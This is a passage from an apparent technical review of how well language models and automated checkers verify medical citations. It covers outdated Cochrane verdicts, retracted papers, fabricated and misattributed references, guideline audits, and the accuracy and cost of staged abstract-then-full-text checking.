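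Zhou and colleagues found that results got worse when they removed 20% of the graph's concepts or added 20% false links. A path in the graph also shows only that a relationship is on record, whereas a Cochrane review would show whether the evidence for it was one small study or 33 trials.

### Reviews that change their conclusions

Even the best reference can become outdated. Vladika and colleagues collected Cochrane reviews published up to January 2024 and found 1,535 questions with more than one review. The verdict had changed for 512 of them, about a third.

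Most changes were to or from "not enough information". This was the earlier verdict in 237 cases and the latest one in another 160. In the other 115, or 7% of the 1,535 questions, the verdict switched between support and refutation. A citation to an older review is therefore more likely to be wrong about how certain the evidence is than about which way it points.

To test whether models had memorized old verdicts, Vladika and colleagues asked eight of them the 512 questions without any text. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three verdicts at random. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, by up to 4.8 points of F1, while Llama 3.3 matched the new ones better by 7.4 points. These models, which are now old, seem to have a real but modest tendency to repeat old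 conclusions.

One likely cause is that older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. In OLMo 2's training data, which is public, the titles of early Cochrane reviews appeared more often than those of recent ones. Adding the first result of a PubMed search to the prompt improved the models' answers, so even a simple search can help a judge whose knowledge is outdated.

### Retracted papers

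Retractions should be easier to handle than gradual changes in the evidence, because the journal issues a public notice, but models working from memory still rarely take them into account. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each of 61 claims from well-known retracted articles was true. About two thirds of the replies were positive, including those that called a claim partly true. Only 1% said outright that a claim was false.

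Some of the claims may be true despite the retraction, so not every positive reply was a mistake. One clear error concerned a fossil presented as the earliest known species of cheetah. The fossil was a forgery and the journal had retracted the article in 2012, but GPT-4o mini answered that the claim was true. Its replies were more cautious on some prominent health topics and consistently cast doubt on three claims about COVID-19.

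The same model also rated the quality of 217 articles that journals had retracted or corrected, or that others had raised concerns about. It wrote 30 reports on each article, using its title and abstract, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction.

Asking a model directly whether an article has been retracted helps little. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no for 82% to 88% of the articles, often explaining that the text gave no sign of a retraction. When they did recognise a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. They wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of nearly 49,000 usable answers about articles that had not been retracted.

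Tools with web access do better but remain unreliable. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. Each tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the retracted one, and state whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five tasks right for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get all five right for any article. SciSpace included the retracted article in its overview or list without a warning in 8 of 15 cases, and ChatGPT 5 did so in 3. The scoring was strict and counted a reply that called an article "controversial" as wrong, but a reader could easily miss that hint.

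A checker can avoid much of this failure by looking up an article's status in a database such as Retraction Watch's. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models he tested identified them as retracted in eight of nine attempts when given the full texts. A checker that fetches the current title along with the abstract may therefore catch cases that it would miss with an old copy. The lookup still needs care, because the judges tested by Shah and colleagues missed outdated documents when a record of replacements had gaps.

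*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well a research system avoids retracted work:

*R* = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations used as support).

An answer with 40 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, would score 0.975. The score is easy to compute, but it will be close to 1 on most topics because retracted papers are rare. It also treats all citations alike. If the retracted paper is the only trial of the drug in question, the answer's main claim has lost its support. The checker should then return "not enough information" for that claim and search for other trials, since the retraction alone does not show that the drug is ineffective.

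## Audits of citations in medical answers and guidelines

Researchers have used judges and verifiers to audit the citations in chatbots' answers, published papers and clinical guidelines. In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, which asked seven models to answer 800 medical questions and give sources. According to Everything PR News, half of the questions came from r/AskDocs, the Reddit forum that MedScore also used, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from Mayo Clinic texts. A language model split the answers into statements, and a judge compared each statement with the web pages that the answer cited for it.

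Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something that their sources did not fully support. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. These two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, whereas about half of GPT-4o's answers were.

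In a 2024 preprint of the audit, GPT-4 was the judge and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. If a judge with that accuracy were equally likely to err in either direction, a measured share of 30% would correspond to a true share of about 24%. The audit tested old models, so its percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### Real references and supported claims

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and plans. SourceCheckup tests whether sources support claims, but many audits test only whether they exist. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 150 prompts to OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, and examined all 4,979 citations in its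 answers. They could not confirm any fabricated references and found attribution errors in only three abstracts.

This is strong evidence that OpenEvidence's references exist, but Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported its claims. In the tests by Jung and colleagues, the judge found that about half of OpenEvidence's answers contradicted a Cochrane review. An answer can apparently cite only real references and still reach a doubtful conclusion.

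A model can also avoid fabricated references by being vague. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* covers questions about surgery for hypospadias, a condition in which a boy's urethra opens in the wrong place. Two reviewers classified every reference and found no fabrications among Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40, but 34 of these mentioned a guideline without enough detail to identify it, and only 3 were fully verifiable. The reviewers classified 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references as fabricated, though this category included any article they couldn't retrieve. All 47 of OpenEvidence's references were verifiable.

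### Seven citation formats

Jin and colleagues used Med-V1, their small trained verifier, to measure whether cited articles exist and whether they support the claims they are cited for. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions from MedAESQA with citations in seven formats. Five were standard reference styles, which give details such as the authors, title and journal. The other two gave only an identifier, either the article's PubMed number (PMID) or its DOI, a permanent code for a publication.

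Jin and colleagues counted a citation as fabricated if it had no match in PubMed. They counted each remaining citation as supporting the claim if its Med-V1 score was +1 or +2.

| Format | Citations with a match | GPT-4o: matched citations without support | GPT-5: matched citations without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLM, AMA or Vancouver style | 61% to 83% | 43% to 56% (all five styles) | 45% to 53% (all five styles) |
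| APA or MLA style | 45% to 50% | Same range | Same range |
| PMID only | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| DOI only | Few | More than 80% | 48% |

Asking for PMIDs produced the highest share of citations that existed and the lowest share that supported the claim. PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some article. A made-up PMID will therefore usually point to a real paper on an unrelated subject. A made-up DOI is much less likely to match a real paper.

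An audit needs to measure both the share of citations that match an article and the share of those matches that support their claims. When GPT-5 gave PMIDs, all of its citations matched an article, but only about 14 in 100 supported their claims. If a standard citation style produced 70 matches per 100 citations and half of those matches supported their claims, 35 of the 100 citations would meet both criteria.

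GPT-5 made 18.6 to 36.3 claims per answer, depending on the format, compared with 5.1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. But only 2.6 to 8.3 of GPT-5's claims per answer were supported, compared with 0.2 to 3.2 of GPT-4o's. Jin and colleagues compare these figures with 10.3 supported claims per answer for human experts. Since 10.3 is also the total number of claims in the experts' answers, they seem to assume that all of the experts' citations supported their claims.

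Some of the apparent fabrications may be real articles that the software failed to find. PubMed's matching tool may also handle some citation styles better than others, which could explain part of the gap between Vancouver and APA. Med-V1 checked only abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full articles.

The similar rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are weak evidence that their citations are equally reliable. Med-V1 agreed with the expert labels on about 75% of MedAESQA pairs. If it were right 75% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims, a true gap of ten percentage points between the two models would be measured as five, which would be hard to detect with only 40 questions.

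### Wrong identifiers in answers with web search

The models in that audit seem to have cited articles from memory, but many chatbots now search the web. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search on. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, according to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), a summary of their preprint. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's.

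Only 0.6% of the errors were outright fabrications. In 77% of them, the reference had a valid PubMed identifier that belonged to a completely different article, which Shin and colleagues call misattribution. A reader who only checks that the link works would miss a misattribution, because the link leads to a real paper.

If a reference has the right title but the wrong identifier, the article with that title may still support the claim. A checker would have to compare the claim with the article to find out. A wrong identifier therefore does not prove the problem Yesil Science describes, in which answers cite real papers for claims the papers do not contain.

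The error rate did not differ significantly between topics with many publications and topics with few. However, the p-value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this is weak evidence that the error rates are the same.

Shi and colleagues, in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, tested six AI systems that produce medical research manuscripts and found that between 2.9% and 36.8% of the references were hallucinated, depending on the system.

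### How the error rate affects the value of a flag

Shin and colleagues also tested an automatic check based on chain-of-verification, in which a language model answers a series of separate checking questions. Experts had classified 62 of 270 references as problematic. The check flagged 60 of the 62, including every misattribution and fabrication, for a sensitivity of 96.8%. Its specificity was 98.6%, meaning it wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 good references.

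About 95% of its flags were therefore right, but this depends on how many references are bad to begin with. If *p* is the share of bad references,

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × *p* ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The table applies this formula to 10,000 references with the same sensitivity and specificity in every row.

| Share of references that are bad | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
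|---|---|---|---|
| 29.6%, as for Gemini | 2,865 | 99 | 97% |
| 11.5%, as for GPT-5.5 | 1,113 | 124 | 90% |
| 1% | 97 | 139 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 140 | 6% |

As models get better at citing, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, even if the check stays the same. An editor who uses the check on GPT-5.5's reviews could trust most of the flags. If only 1% of references were bad, more than half of the flags would be wrong, and the editor would need to look up each flagged reference before accusing anyone of an error.

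The lower rows are uncertain because the specificity is estimated from only about three false alarms among the 208 good references. When 1% of references are bad, 67% of flags would be right if there had been one false alarm, and 25% if there had been six.

Fabricated references in published papers are rarer still. In *Fabricated citations*, a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues report an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, they found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about 4 in every 100,000. If the check that Shin and colleagues tested were run on all 97.1 million, it would flag about 3,900 of the fabricated references and about 1.4 million real ones.

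Topaz and colleagues needed a much stricter test, so they counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from all of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They also used filters to remove false positives. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* puts this system's precision at 91%. If that figure applies to the 4,046 flagged references, about 360 were false positives, or fewer than 4 for every million real references.

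This strictness also limits what the audit can find. Topaz and colleagues classed a real title with a wrong identifier as a reference error, not a fabrication, so their count of 4,046 would leave out the most common problem in the cardiology reviews. They also excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. Most of these were to websites, books and reports, but some were probably to invented articles, so the true number of fabrications could be higher.

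Even so, the problem is growing quickly. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one in 2,828 papers had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but the audit cannot show how any particular reference was produced. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as possible causes.

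### Misattributed statements in clinical guidelines

Jin and colleagues also looked for unsupported statements in clinical guidelines. They collected 6,152 freely available guideline articles from 2015 to 2025 and extracted statements that each cited a single article. GPT-4o-mini removed uncheckable statements, such as those with unclear pronouns, leaving about 57,000. Med-V1 then compared these with the abstracts of the cited articles.

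Med-V1 rated 54% of the statements as supported, 5% (about 2,700) as contradicted, and the other 41% or so as neutral. Many of the neutral statements may have good citations, because a guideline often relies on a detail that appears only in the full article.

Two annotators reviewed 100 of the supposed contradictions, 50 strong and 50 partial. They confirmed 32 as misattributions, meaning that the cited article contradicted the statement, not that an identifier was wrong. The other 68 came from Med-V1 errors, poorly formed statements, abstracts with too little detail, or other causes.

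Of the 32 confirmed cases, 17 were about whether a treatment works. For example, one guideline cited a small pilot trial to support the claim that leg exercises before knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after the operation, but the trial found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. Another eight were about risks or causes. Such errors could affect patients, although the advice may still be right if other studies support it.

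The sample allows a rough estimate of how many flags were real misattributions. Med-V1 flagged about 1,100 strong contradictions and 1,600 partial ones. The total would be about 700 if all 32 confirmed cases came from the strong group, and about 1,000 if they all came from the partial group. Both estimates are less than 2% of the statements.

Med-V1 therefore raised unconfirmed flags on only 3% to 4% of the remaining statements, but these made up two thirds of all its flags. As in the table above, this is because most guideline citations do not contradict their statements, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false flags than true ones. The flags still help direct a reviewer's attention, since 100 statements picked at random would probably contain far fewer than 32 contradictions.

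The audit cannot show how many misattributions Med-V1 missed, because nobody reviewed a sample of the statements it passed. The annotators also read Med-V1's reasoning, which could have influenced some of their decisions.

### Exact quotes that support only part of a claim

An exact quote from the source saves readers from searching a whole article. *Verifiable by Construction* tested how well fourteen models could supply such quotes. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from four American guidelines, which covered heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short, exact quote after each claim.

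Software checked that the quotes appeared in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotes for each claim supported every point in it. If they did not, and the claim contained a detail missing from the quotes, DeepSeek searched for that detail in the sections the model had read. The table shows results for six of the fourteen models as percentages of all the claims each model made.

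| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Fully supported by the model's quotes | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Of Opus 5's 645 claims with an exact quote, DeepSeek rated 244 as fully supported, 399 as partially supported and 2 as unsupported. It found no contradictions. Opus 5's 37.1% therefore does not mean that most of its claims were wrong.

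In a typical example, Opus wrote that a patient should take 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The quote included the drug, dose and purpose but not the starting week, so the claim was only partially supported, though the starting week could still be correct.

The missing details were usually in the text that Opus had read. DeepSeek looked for better quotes for 345 of the partially supported claims and found them for 316, which raised the share with full support to 85.1%. Software confirmed that the new passages were exact quotes, but no separate judge checked whether they supplied the missing support, so this figure may be somewhat high.

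The first score was low partly because the researchers asked for a short quote. When they asked instead for a quote that supported every point in the claim, Opus's score rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. Opus also wrote longer claims, which need more evidence. If Opus's claims had the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4's, about 45% of its claims with a quote would have had full support, instead of 38%. GPT-5.4 reached 77%, so length explains only a small part of the gap.

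DeepSeek was also slightly stricter than people. Two of the study's authors labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing its verdicts. Both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts, but one rated 4 of its 30 "partially supported" claims as fully supported, and the other rated 5 that way. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, found full support for 30% of Opus's claims with quotes. Scores also varied between runs. With all claims counted, Opus scored about 43% in two repeats of the main test.

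Citation placement can also lower a model's score. GPT-4.1 mini often put all its citations at the end of an answer. The scoring rule credits a citation only to the nearest claim before it, so only half of the model's claims counted as cited. When a citation could apply to the three preceding claims, the share rose to 84%. Putting citations at the end makes an answer harder to check but doesn't change its medical content.

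The conditions were favourable because every question came from a guideline section that contained the answer. In ordinary use, a model may find no suitable source and add details from memory, so a detail missing from the cited source could be a stronger sign of error than it was here.

A partial verdict is more worrying when the claim goes further than the quote. DeepSeek found 54 such cases among Opus's claims. Of these, 40 made a recommendation or finding sound stronger than the guideline did, 9 applied advice to a wider group of patients, and 5 presented an association as a cause. If the guideline itself is more cautious than the claim, a longer quote would not fix the problem, and a patient who follows the claim could receive a treatment that the guideline does not recommend for them.

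## Coverage, cost and staged checking

A citation check only works for claims whose sources can be found and read. If a chatbot tells a patient to chew aspirin and cites nothing, there is no article to compare with the advice. The advice may still be right, so a missing citation reduces the check's coverage but doesn't show that the advice is wrong.

### Claims and papers out of reach

For a citation check, coverage is roughly

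coverage = share of claims with a citation × share of citations that match a publication × share of those publications with readable text.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) searched three databases for 69,557 citations written by models and matched 40,529 of them, or 58%. The rest include invented references and probably some real works that the databases lack. If 80% of claims had a citation and 95% of the matched publications had a readable abstract, coverage would be 0.80 × 0.58 × 0.95, or 44% of claims. Tools that search before they answer should have much higher coverage, since almost all their references exist.

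Claims that cannot be checked may also be wrong more often than those that can. *MagTrace* (2026) tested models on the magnetic order of materials, the pattern in which their atoms' magnetism lines up. When a model cited papers from memory, none of the cited titles led to a paper for 25% of the orders that had a citation to look up. Of the 122 citations with an abstract, 21 (17%) contradicted the claim, compared with 65 of 1,274 (5%) after a single search. Answers from memory were harder to check and more often wrong when they could be checked, so an error rate calculated only from checked claims could be too low.

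Paywalls reduce coverage further. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a tool that checks manuscripts, assumes it can download the full text of 30 of a typical paper's 50 references. Coverage seems better in biomedicine. Sadeghi and colleagues searched for 412 papers cited in a scientific data set and found abstracts for 94.9% and full texts for 80.8%. The overlap, calculated from their counts, is as follows:

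| What the search found | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract and full text | 317 | 76.9% |
| Abstract only | 74 | 18.0% |
| Full text only | 16 | 3.9% |
| Neither | 5 | 1.2% |

About three quarters of the full texts came from PubMed Central, a free archive, and a model found the rest by searching the web. The median full text took 2 seconds to fetch, but one in twenty took about 57 seconds or more, which would be a long wait for a patient using a chatbot.

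### What an abstract can settle

A 250-word abstract leaves out most of an article's details. In *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether abstracts supported claims that expert curators had written about the genes of *Dictyostelium*, a social amoeba. Each claim was paired with the article its curators had cited. Of 1,857 pairs, the abstract supported the claim in full detail in 816 (44%), supported only its core in 654 (35%), and was insufficient in 387 (21%). One claim states that a gene's activity peaks 20 hours into development, but the abstract describes the study only in general terms.

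A language model helped assign these labels, so the shares are approximate. But the citations came from curators and are presumably good, so a strict check against abstracts could fail to confirm more than half of a set of sound citations.

Abstracts can also lead a judge to accept claims that the full article does not support. *Less is More* (2026) cites research showing that biomedical abstracts sometimes leave out harms, give numbers that differ from those in the article, or draw conclusions stronger than the results allow. Suppose an abstract describes a drug as well tolerated, but a table in the article shows more bleeding among the patients who took it. A judge with only the abstract would return "support" for the claim that the drug is safe.

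The full text solves these problems only if the checker finds the right sentences in it. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to pick evidence for citations in information science. The scores below are averages across nine small trained classifiers.

| Evidence given to the classifier | Share of human-chosen sentences found | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
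| Abstract | Not applicable | 0.444 |
| Full text, word-matching search | 38% | 0.425 |
| Full text, word-matching search with a rewritten claim | 45% | 0.430 |
| Full text, search by a language model | 50% | 0.439 |
| Full text, search by a language model with a rewritten claim | 64% | 0.551 |
| Sentences chosen by people | 100% | 0.550 |

The first three full-text searches did no better than the abstract, but the fourth matched the human selection. For the fourth, a model first cut the claim down to the part the citation was meant to support and rephrased it as a finding of "the study". The test set had only 144 citations, but the gap of 0.1 held for several kinds of classifier. It also fits the earlier experiment in which a well-chosen 11% of a source was nearly as useful as all of it.

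### Abstract first, full text if needed

DeepSciVerify, built by Sadeghi and colleagues, fetches the full text only when the abstract is not enough to judge the claim. A model first splits the citation into its title, web address and identifiers. Software looks for the abstract by identifier, then by title, and finally through a web search. GPT-5.4 compares the claim with the abstract. If its verdict is "support" or "contradict", the check ends. If the verdict is "not enough information", software fetches the article and picks the two passages closest in meaning to the claim. GPT-4 then gives the final verdict from those passages and the abstract.

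The title search uses a loose matching rule that requires at least 30% of the main words in the cited title to appear in the title found. An article called "Aspirin and bowel cancer" would match a citation to "Aspirin for acute stroke", because it contains "aspirin", one of the cited title's three main words. The accuracy test would not show how often this happens, because its data set, SciTance, already supplies an abstract for every claim.

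These are the results on its 91 test claims.

| Where the check ended | Claims | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the abstract | 61 (67%) | 57 | 4 |
| At the full-text stage | 30 (33%) | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 91 | 79 | 12 |

The published Micro-F1, which here equals accuracy, is 86.7. That is 4.5 points above GPT-4 with abstracts alone, the best abstract-only check. These scores are consistent with 78 and 74 correct answers out of 90, so the lead is about four claims. A different sample of the same size could easily have produced no lead or a lead of eight claims.

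Full text explains only part of the lead. When a single model did both stages, the scores were 79.1 for GPT-5.4, 81.3 for GPT-4 and 82.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pairing two different models seems to have helped, and Sadeghi and colleagues chose the pair using 565 claims outside the test set. The score fell to 83.3 when a language model picked the passages instead of the similarity search.

The test may undervalue the full text. SciTance pairs each claim with an abstract and labels the claim "not enough information" if the abstract does not address it. If the full article supports such a claim, "support" is the better verdict, but the test counts it as an error. This may explain some of the seven full-text verdicts that were on the wrong side.

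### Cautious and confident judges

On the 565 other claims, the judges tended to make opposite errors when given only the abstract. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "support" for 34% of the claims that the abstract left undecided. GPT-4, the oldest judge, was the most balanced, correctly labelling 81% of supported claims, 86% of contradicted claims and 74% of undecided claims.

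A judge that is too cautious or too lenient makes errors in a single-stage check, but in a staged check, a cautious first judge mainly costs money. With SciTance's mix of labels, 1,000 claims would include about 383 supported and 274 undecided ones. GPT-5.4 would send about 126 of the supported claims to an unnecessary second reading. Sonnet would accept about 93 of the undecided claims, which would then get no second reading.

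No later step can correct such a verdict, because the rule for the final verdict is

final verdict = abstract verdict, if it is "support" or "contradict"; otherwise the full-text verdict.

The four early errors in the test therefore could not be corrected. Even a perfect second stage would have left DeepSciVerify with 87 right out of 91, or 95.6%. The abstract that hides a drug's side effects is a harder case, because the first judge reads it correctly and nothing in it triggers a request for more text. *VERIRAG* (2025) has a similar weakness. Its judge reads short extracts first and can request one full paper, but only if the extracts suggest that the paper contains the needed evidence.

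A developer could reduce the risk by also checking every early "support" verdict on a dangerous subject, such as a dose, against the full text. Sadeghi and colleagues did not test this.

### A budget for 1,000 claims

Suppose that 1,000 claims each cite one real paper, and that the rates above apply to all of them. Abstracts are available for 949 claims, and the first stage settles 636 of these. That leaves 364 claims unsettled, made up of the other 313 and the 51 without an abstract. Full text is available for 293 of them, and these go to the second stage. The other 71 stay unresolved, 59 with only an abstract and 12 with no text at all.

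At the test's error rates, about 42 of the 636 early verdicts and 78 of the 293 later ones would be wrong. The figure of 42 is very uncertain because it is based on only four errors in 61 verdicts. That result is compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 16%, or between 16 and 100 early errors.

The costs below assume 850 input tokens for an abstract check, 2,500 for a passage check and 10,000 for a whole-article check, plus 200 output tokens per check for a verdict and a short explanation. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.2 as OpenAI does for Astra (*Claude Fable 5.2*). The small GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to OpenAI.

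| Check | Astra or Fable | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts only (949 claims) | $14 | $3.50 | $0.18 |
| Staged (949 abstracts, then passages for 293) | $22 | $5.60 | $0.28 |
| Whole article wherever available (808 claims) | $71 | $18 | $0.89 |

Searching the web for the roughly 140 articles missing from PubMed Central would add $1.40 plus the cost of tokens. Reasoning could add far more, because providers charge for it as output. A thousand tokens of reasoning per call would add about $50 to the staged check with Astra. Anthropic's safeguards flag many biology questions sent to Fable and route them to a less capable model, so a developer of a medical checker should record which model produced each verdict.

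Human review costs much more. The doctors who labelled claims for Jung and colleagues took about six minutes per claim, so 1,000 claims would take 100 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $10,000, about 450 times as much as the staged check with Astra.

Measured costs are of the same order as these estimates. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, on 495 claims with their source texts, asking only for a verdict. Astra used an average of 843 input tokens and 10 output tokens per claim, which cost $8.93 per 1,000 claims. Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a probability but no text, cost under $0.05 per 1,000. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 0.738 for Astra and 0.733 for Jev, but Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14%, a difference that could easily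 be worth the extra $9 per 1,000 claims to a hospital.

Med-V1, the small medical verifier described earlier, has no published price per claim. Jin and colleagues report that its training data averages 21 words per claim, 271 per title and abstract, and 133 per explanation. A model this small can process that much text very cheaply. Because it reads only titles and abstracts, it could serve as the first stage of a system like DeepSciVerify but not the second.

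Finding and reading the articles can cost more than judging them. He and colleagues' system cost 1.1 to 1.2 cents per citation, and one cent of that paid for a model to read the full text and find evidence. The cost also depends on the model. *CiteGuard* (2025), which searches for papers as it checks a citation, cost half a cent per citation with DeepSeek-R1, which performed best, and 12 cents with GPT-4o.

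A first check that a reference exists does not need a language model. According to *HALLMARK*, rule-based tools do this for a fraction of a cent, about a hundredth of the cost of a language model. Giving the model search tools multiplied its cost by two to five without a matching gain in accuracy.

### Sending only some claims to an expensive check

The same idea works with a model that needs little compute in front of one that needs more. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses an entailment model to accept a claim immediately if the probability of support is above 0.99, and sends all other claims to a language model. The system rejects a claim only after this second check, so the only errors early stopping can cause are accepted claims that lack support.

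Do Rosario and Atef tested a system that used Jev's answer when its confidence was high and sent the other 30% of claims to Astra. Compared with using Astra for every claim, this cut the cost from $8.93 to $2.92 per 1,000 claims with no detectable change in balanced accuracy, but the share of unsupported claims accepted rose from 14% to 19%. Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random cost $2.81, and the accuracy was also not detectably different from Astra's, so most of the saving came from using Astra less often. Jev's confidence only moderately predicted its mistakes. Both researchers work for a company that sells claim verification, though they report these unflattering comparisons in full. Most of the claims tested were not medical.

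*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) also found large savings when a small model marked students' work and passed only doubtful cases to a large one. This cut costs by 76% with Claude models, 49% with GPT models and 81% with Gemini models. The Gemini pair saved the most but agreed measurably less with human markers than the large model did alone, because the small model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. A developer should check how well confidence predicts accuracy on labelled medical claims before relying on it.

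The first stage can also be a judge that uses no source. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) measures how certain a model is about a claim and whether its reasons for and against the claim are consistent. The method searches for evidence when either measure looks doubtful, and searches repeatedly in the hardest cases. Its three test sets include SciFact, so it has had some testing on scientific claims.

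The screen can miss false claims that the model rates as very likely to be true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and the screen sends 60 of those and 180 of the true ones to the source check. The source check then covers 240 claims instead of 1,000, but 40 false claims never reach it. These are likely to be the ones on which the judge makes the same mistake as the chatbot.

Choosing which claims to check by the harm they could do avoids this dependence on confidence. He and colleagues suggest that publishers give priority to numerical findings, central conclusions and claims with serious practical consequences, but they have not tested this. In a medical answer, the equivalent would be checking every dose, warning and drug interaction against a source, even when the judge is confident.

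### Leaving claims undecided and checking a sample

A checker can also return no verdict when it is unsure. The table shows the results when Do Rosario and Atef kept only Jev's more confident verdicts and used no second model. The last two columns cover only the claims that Jev answered.

| Share of claims answered | "Supported" verdicts that were right | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
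| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 82.8% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

At the strictest setting, Jev rarely accepted an unsupported claim but left 648 of every 1,000 claims open. A doctor spending six minutes on each open claim would need about 65 hours. If a developer picks a setting from this table, the figures for that setting are slightly optimistic, since results may differ on new claims.

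Reference checkers also use abstention. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) sorts references into existing, fabricated and unresolved. The unresolved group includes both real papers with poor records and invented papers that resemble real ones. People who checked 100 references by hand agreed with the software on 75. Some judges also fail to answer, which is different from abstaining. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) found that two small judges they had trained for biomedical tasks gave no readable verdict in 1.6% and 3.6% of cases. Software should count these cases separately or run them again, instead of treating them as "not enough information".

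Whatever the design, only human labels can show how often it is wrong on a developer's own claims. The sample has to include claims that the checker passed, which the guideline review by Jin and colleagues did not. In a staged check, it makes sense to draw a separate random sample from each stage and weight the results:

overall error = sum over stages of (share of verdicts from that stage × error rate in its sample).

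Suppose a doctor reviews 100 of the early verdicts in the budget above and finds 7 wrong, then reviews 100 of the full-text verdicts and finds 27 wrong. Weighted by the 636 early and 293 full-text verdicts, the estimated overall error rate is (636 × 0.07 + 293 × 0.27) ÷ 929, or 13%. The review takes 20 hours and costs about $2,000, roughly 90 times as much as the model calls. Combining the doctor's reviews with the judge's own verdicts can reduce the number of reviews needed for the same precision, but by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

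Even if the doctor found no errors among the 100 early verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 19 wrong verdicts among the 636. Each part of this scheme has had some testing, but none of these studies runs the full sequence of screen, source check, abstention and human-checked sample on medical answers.
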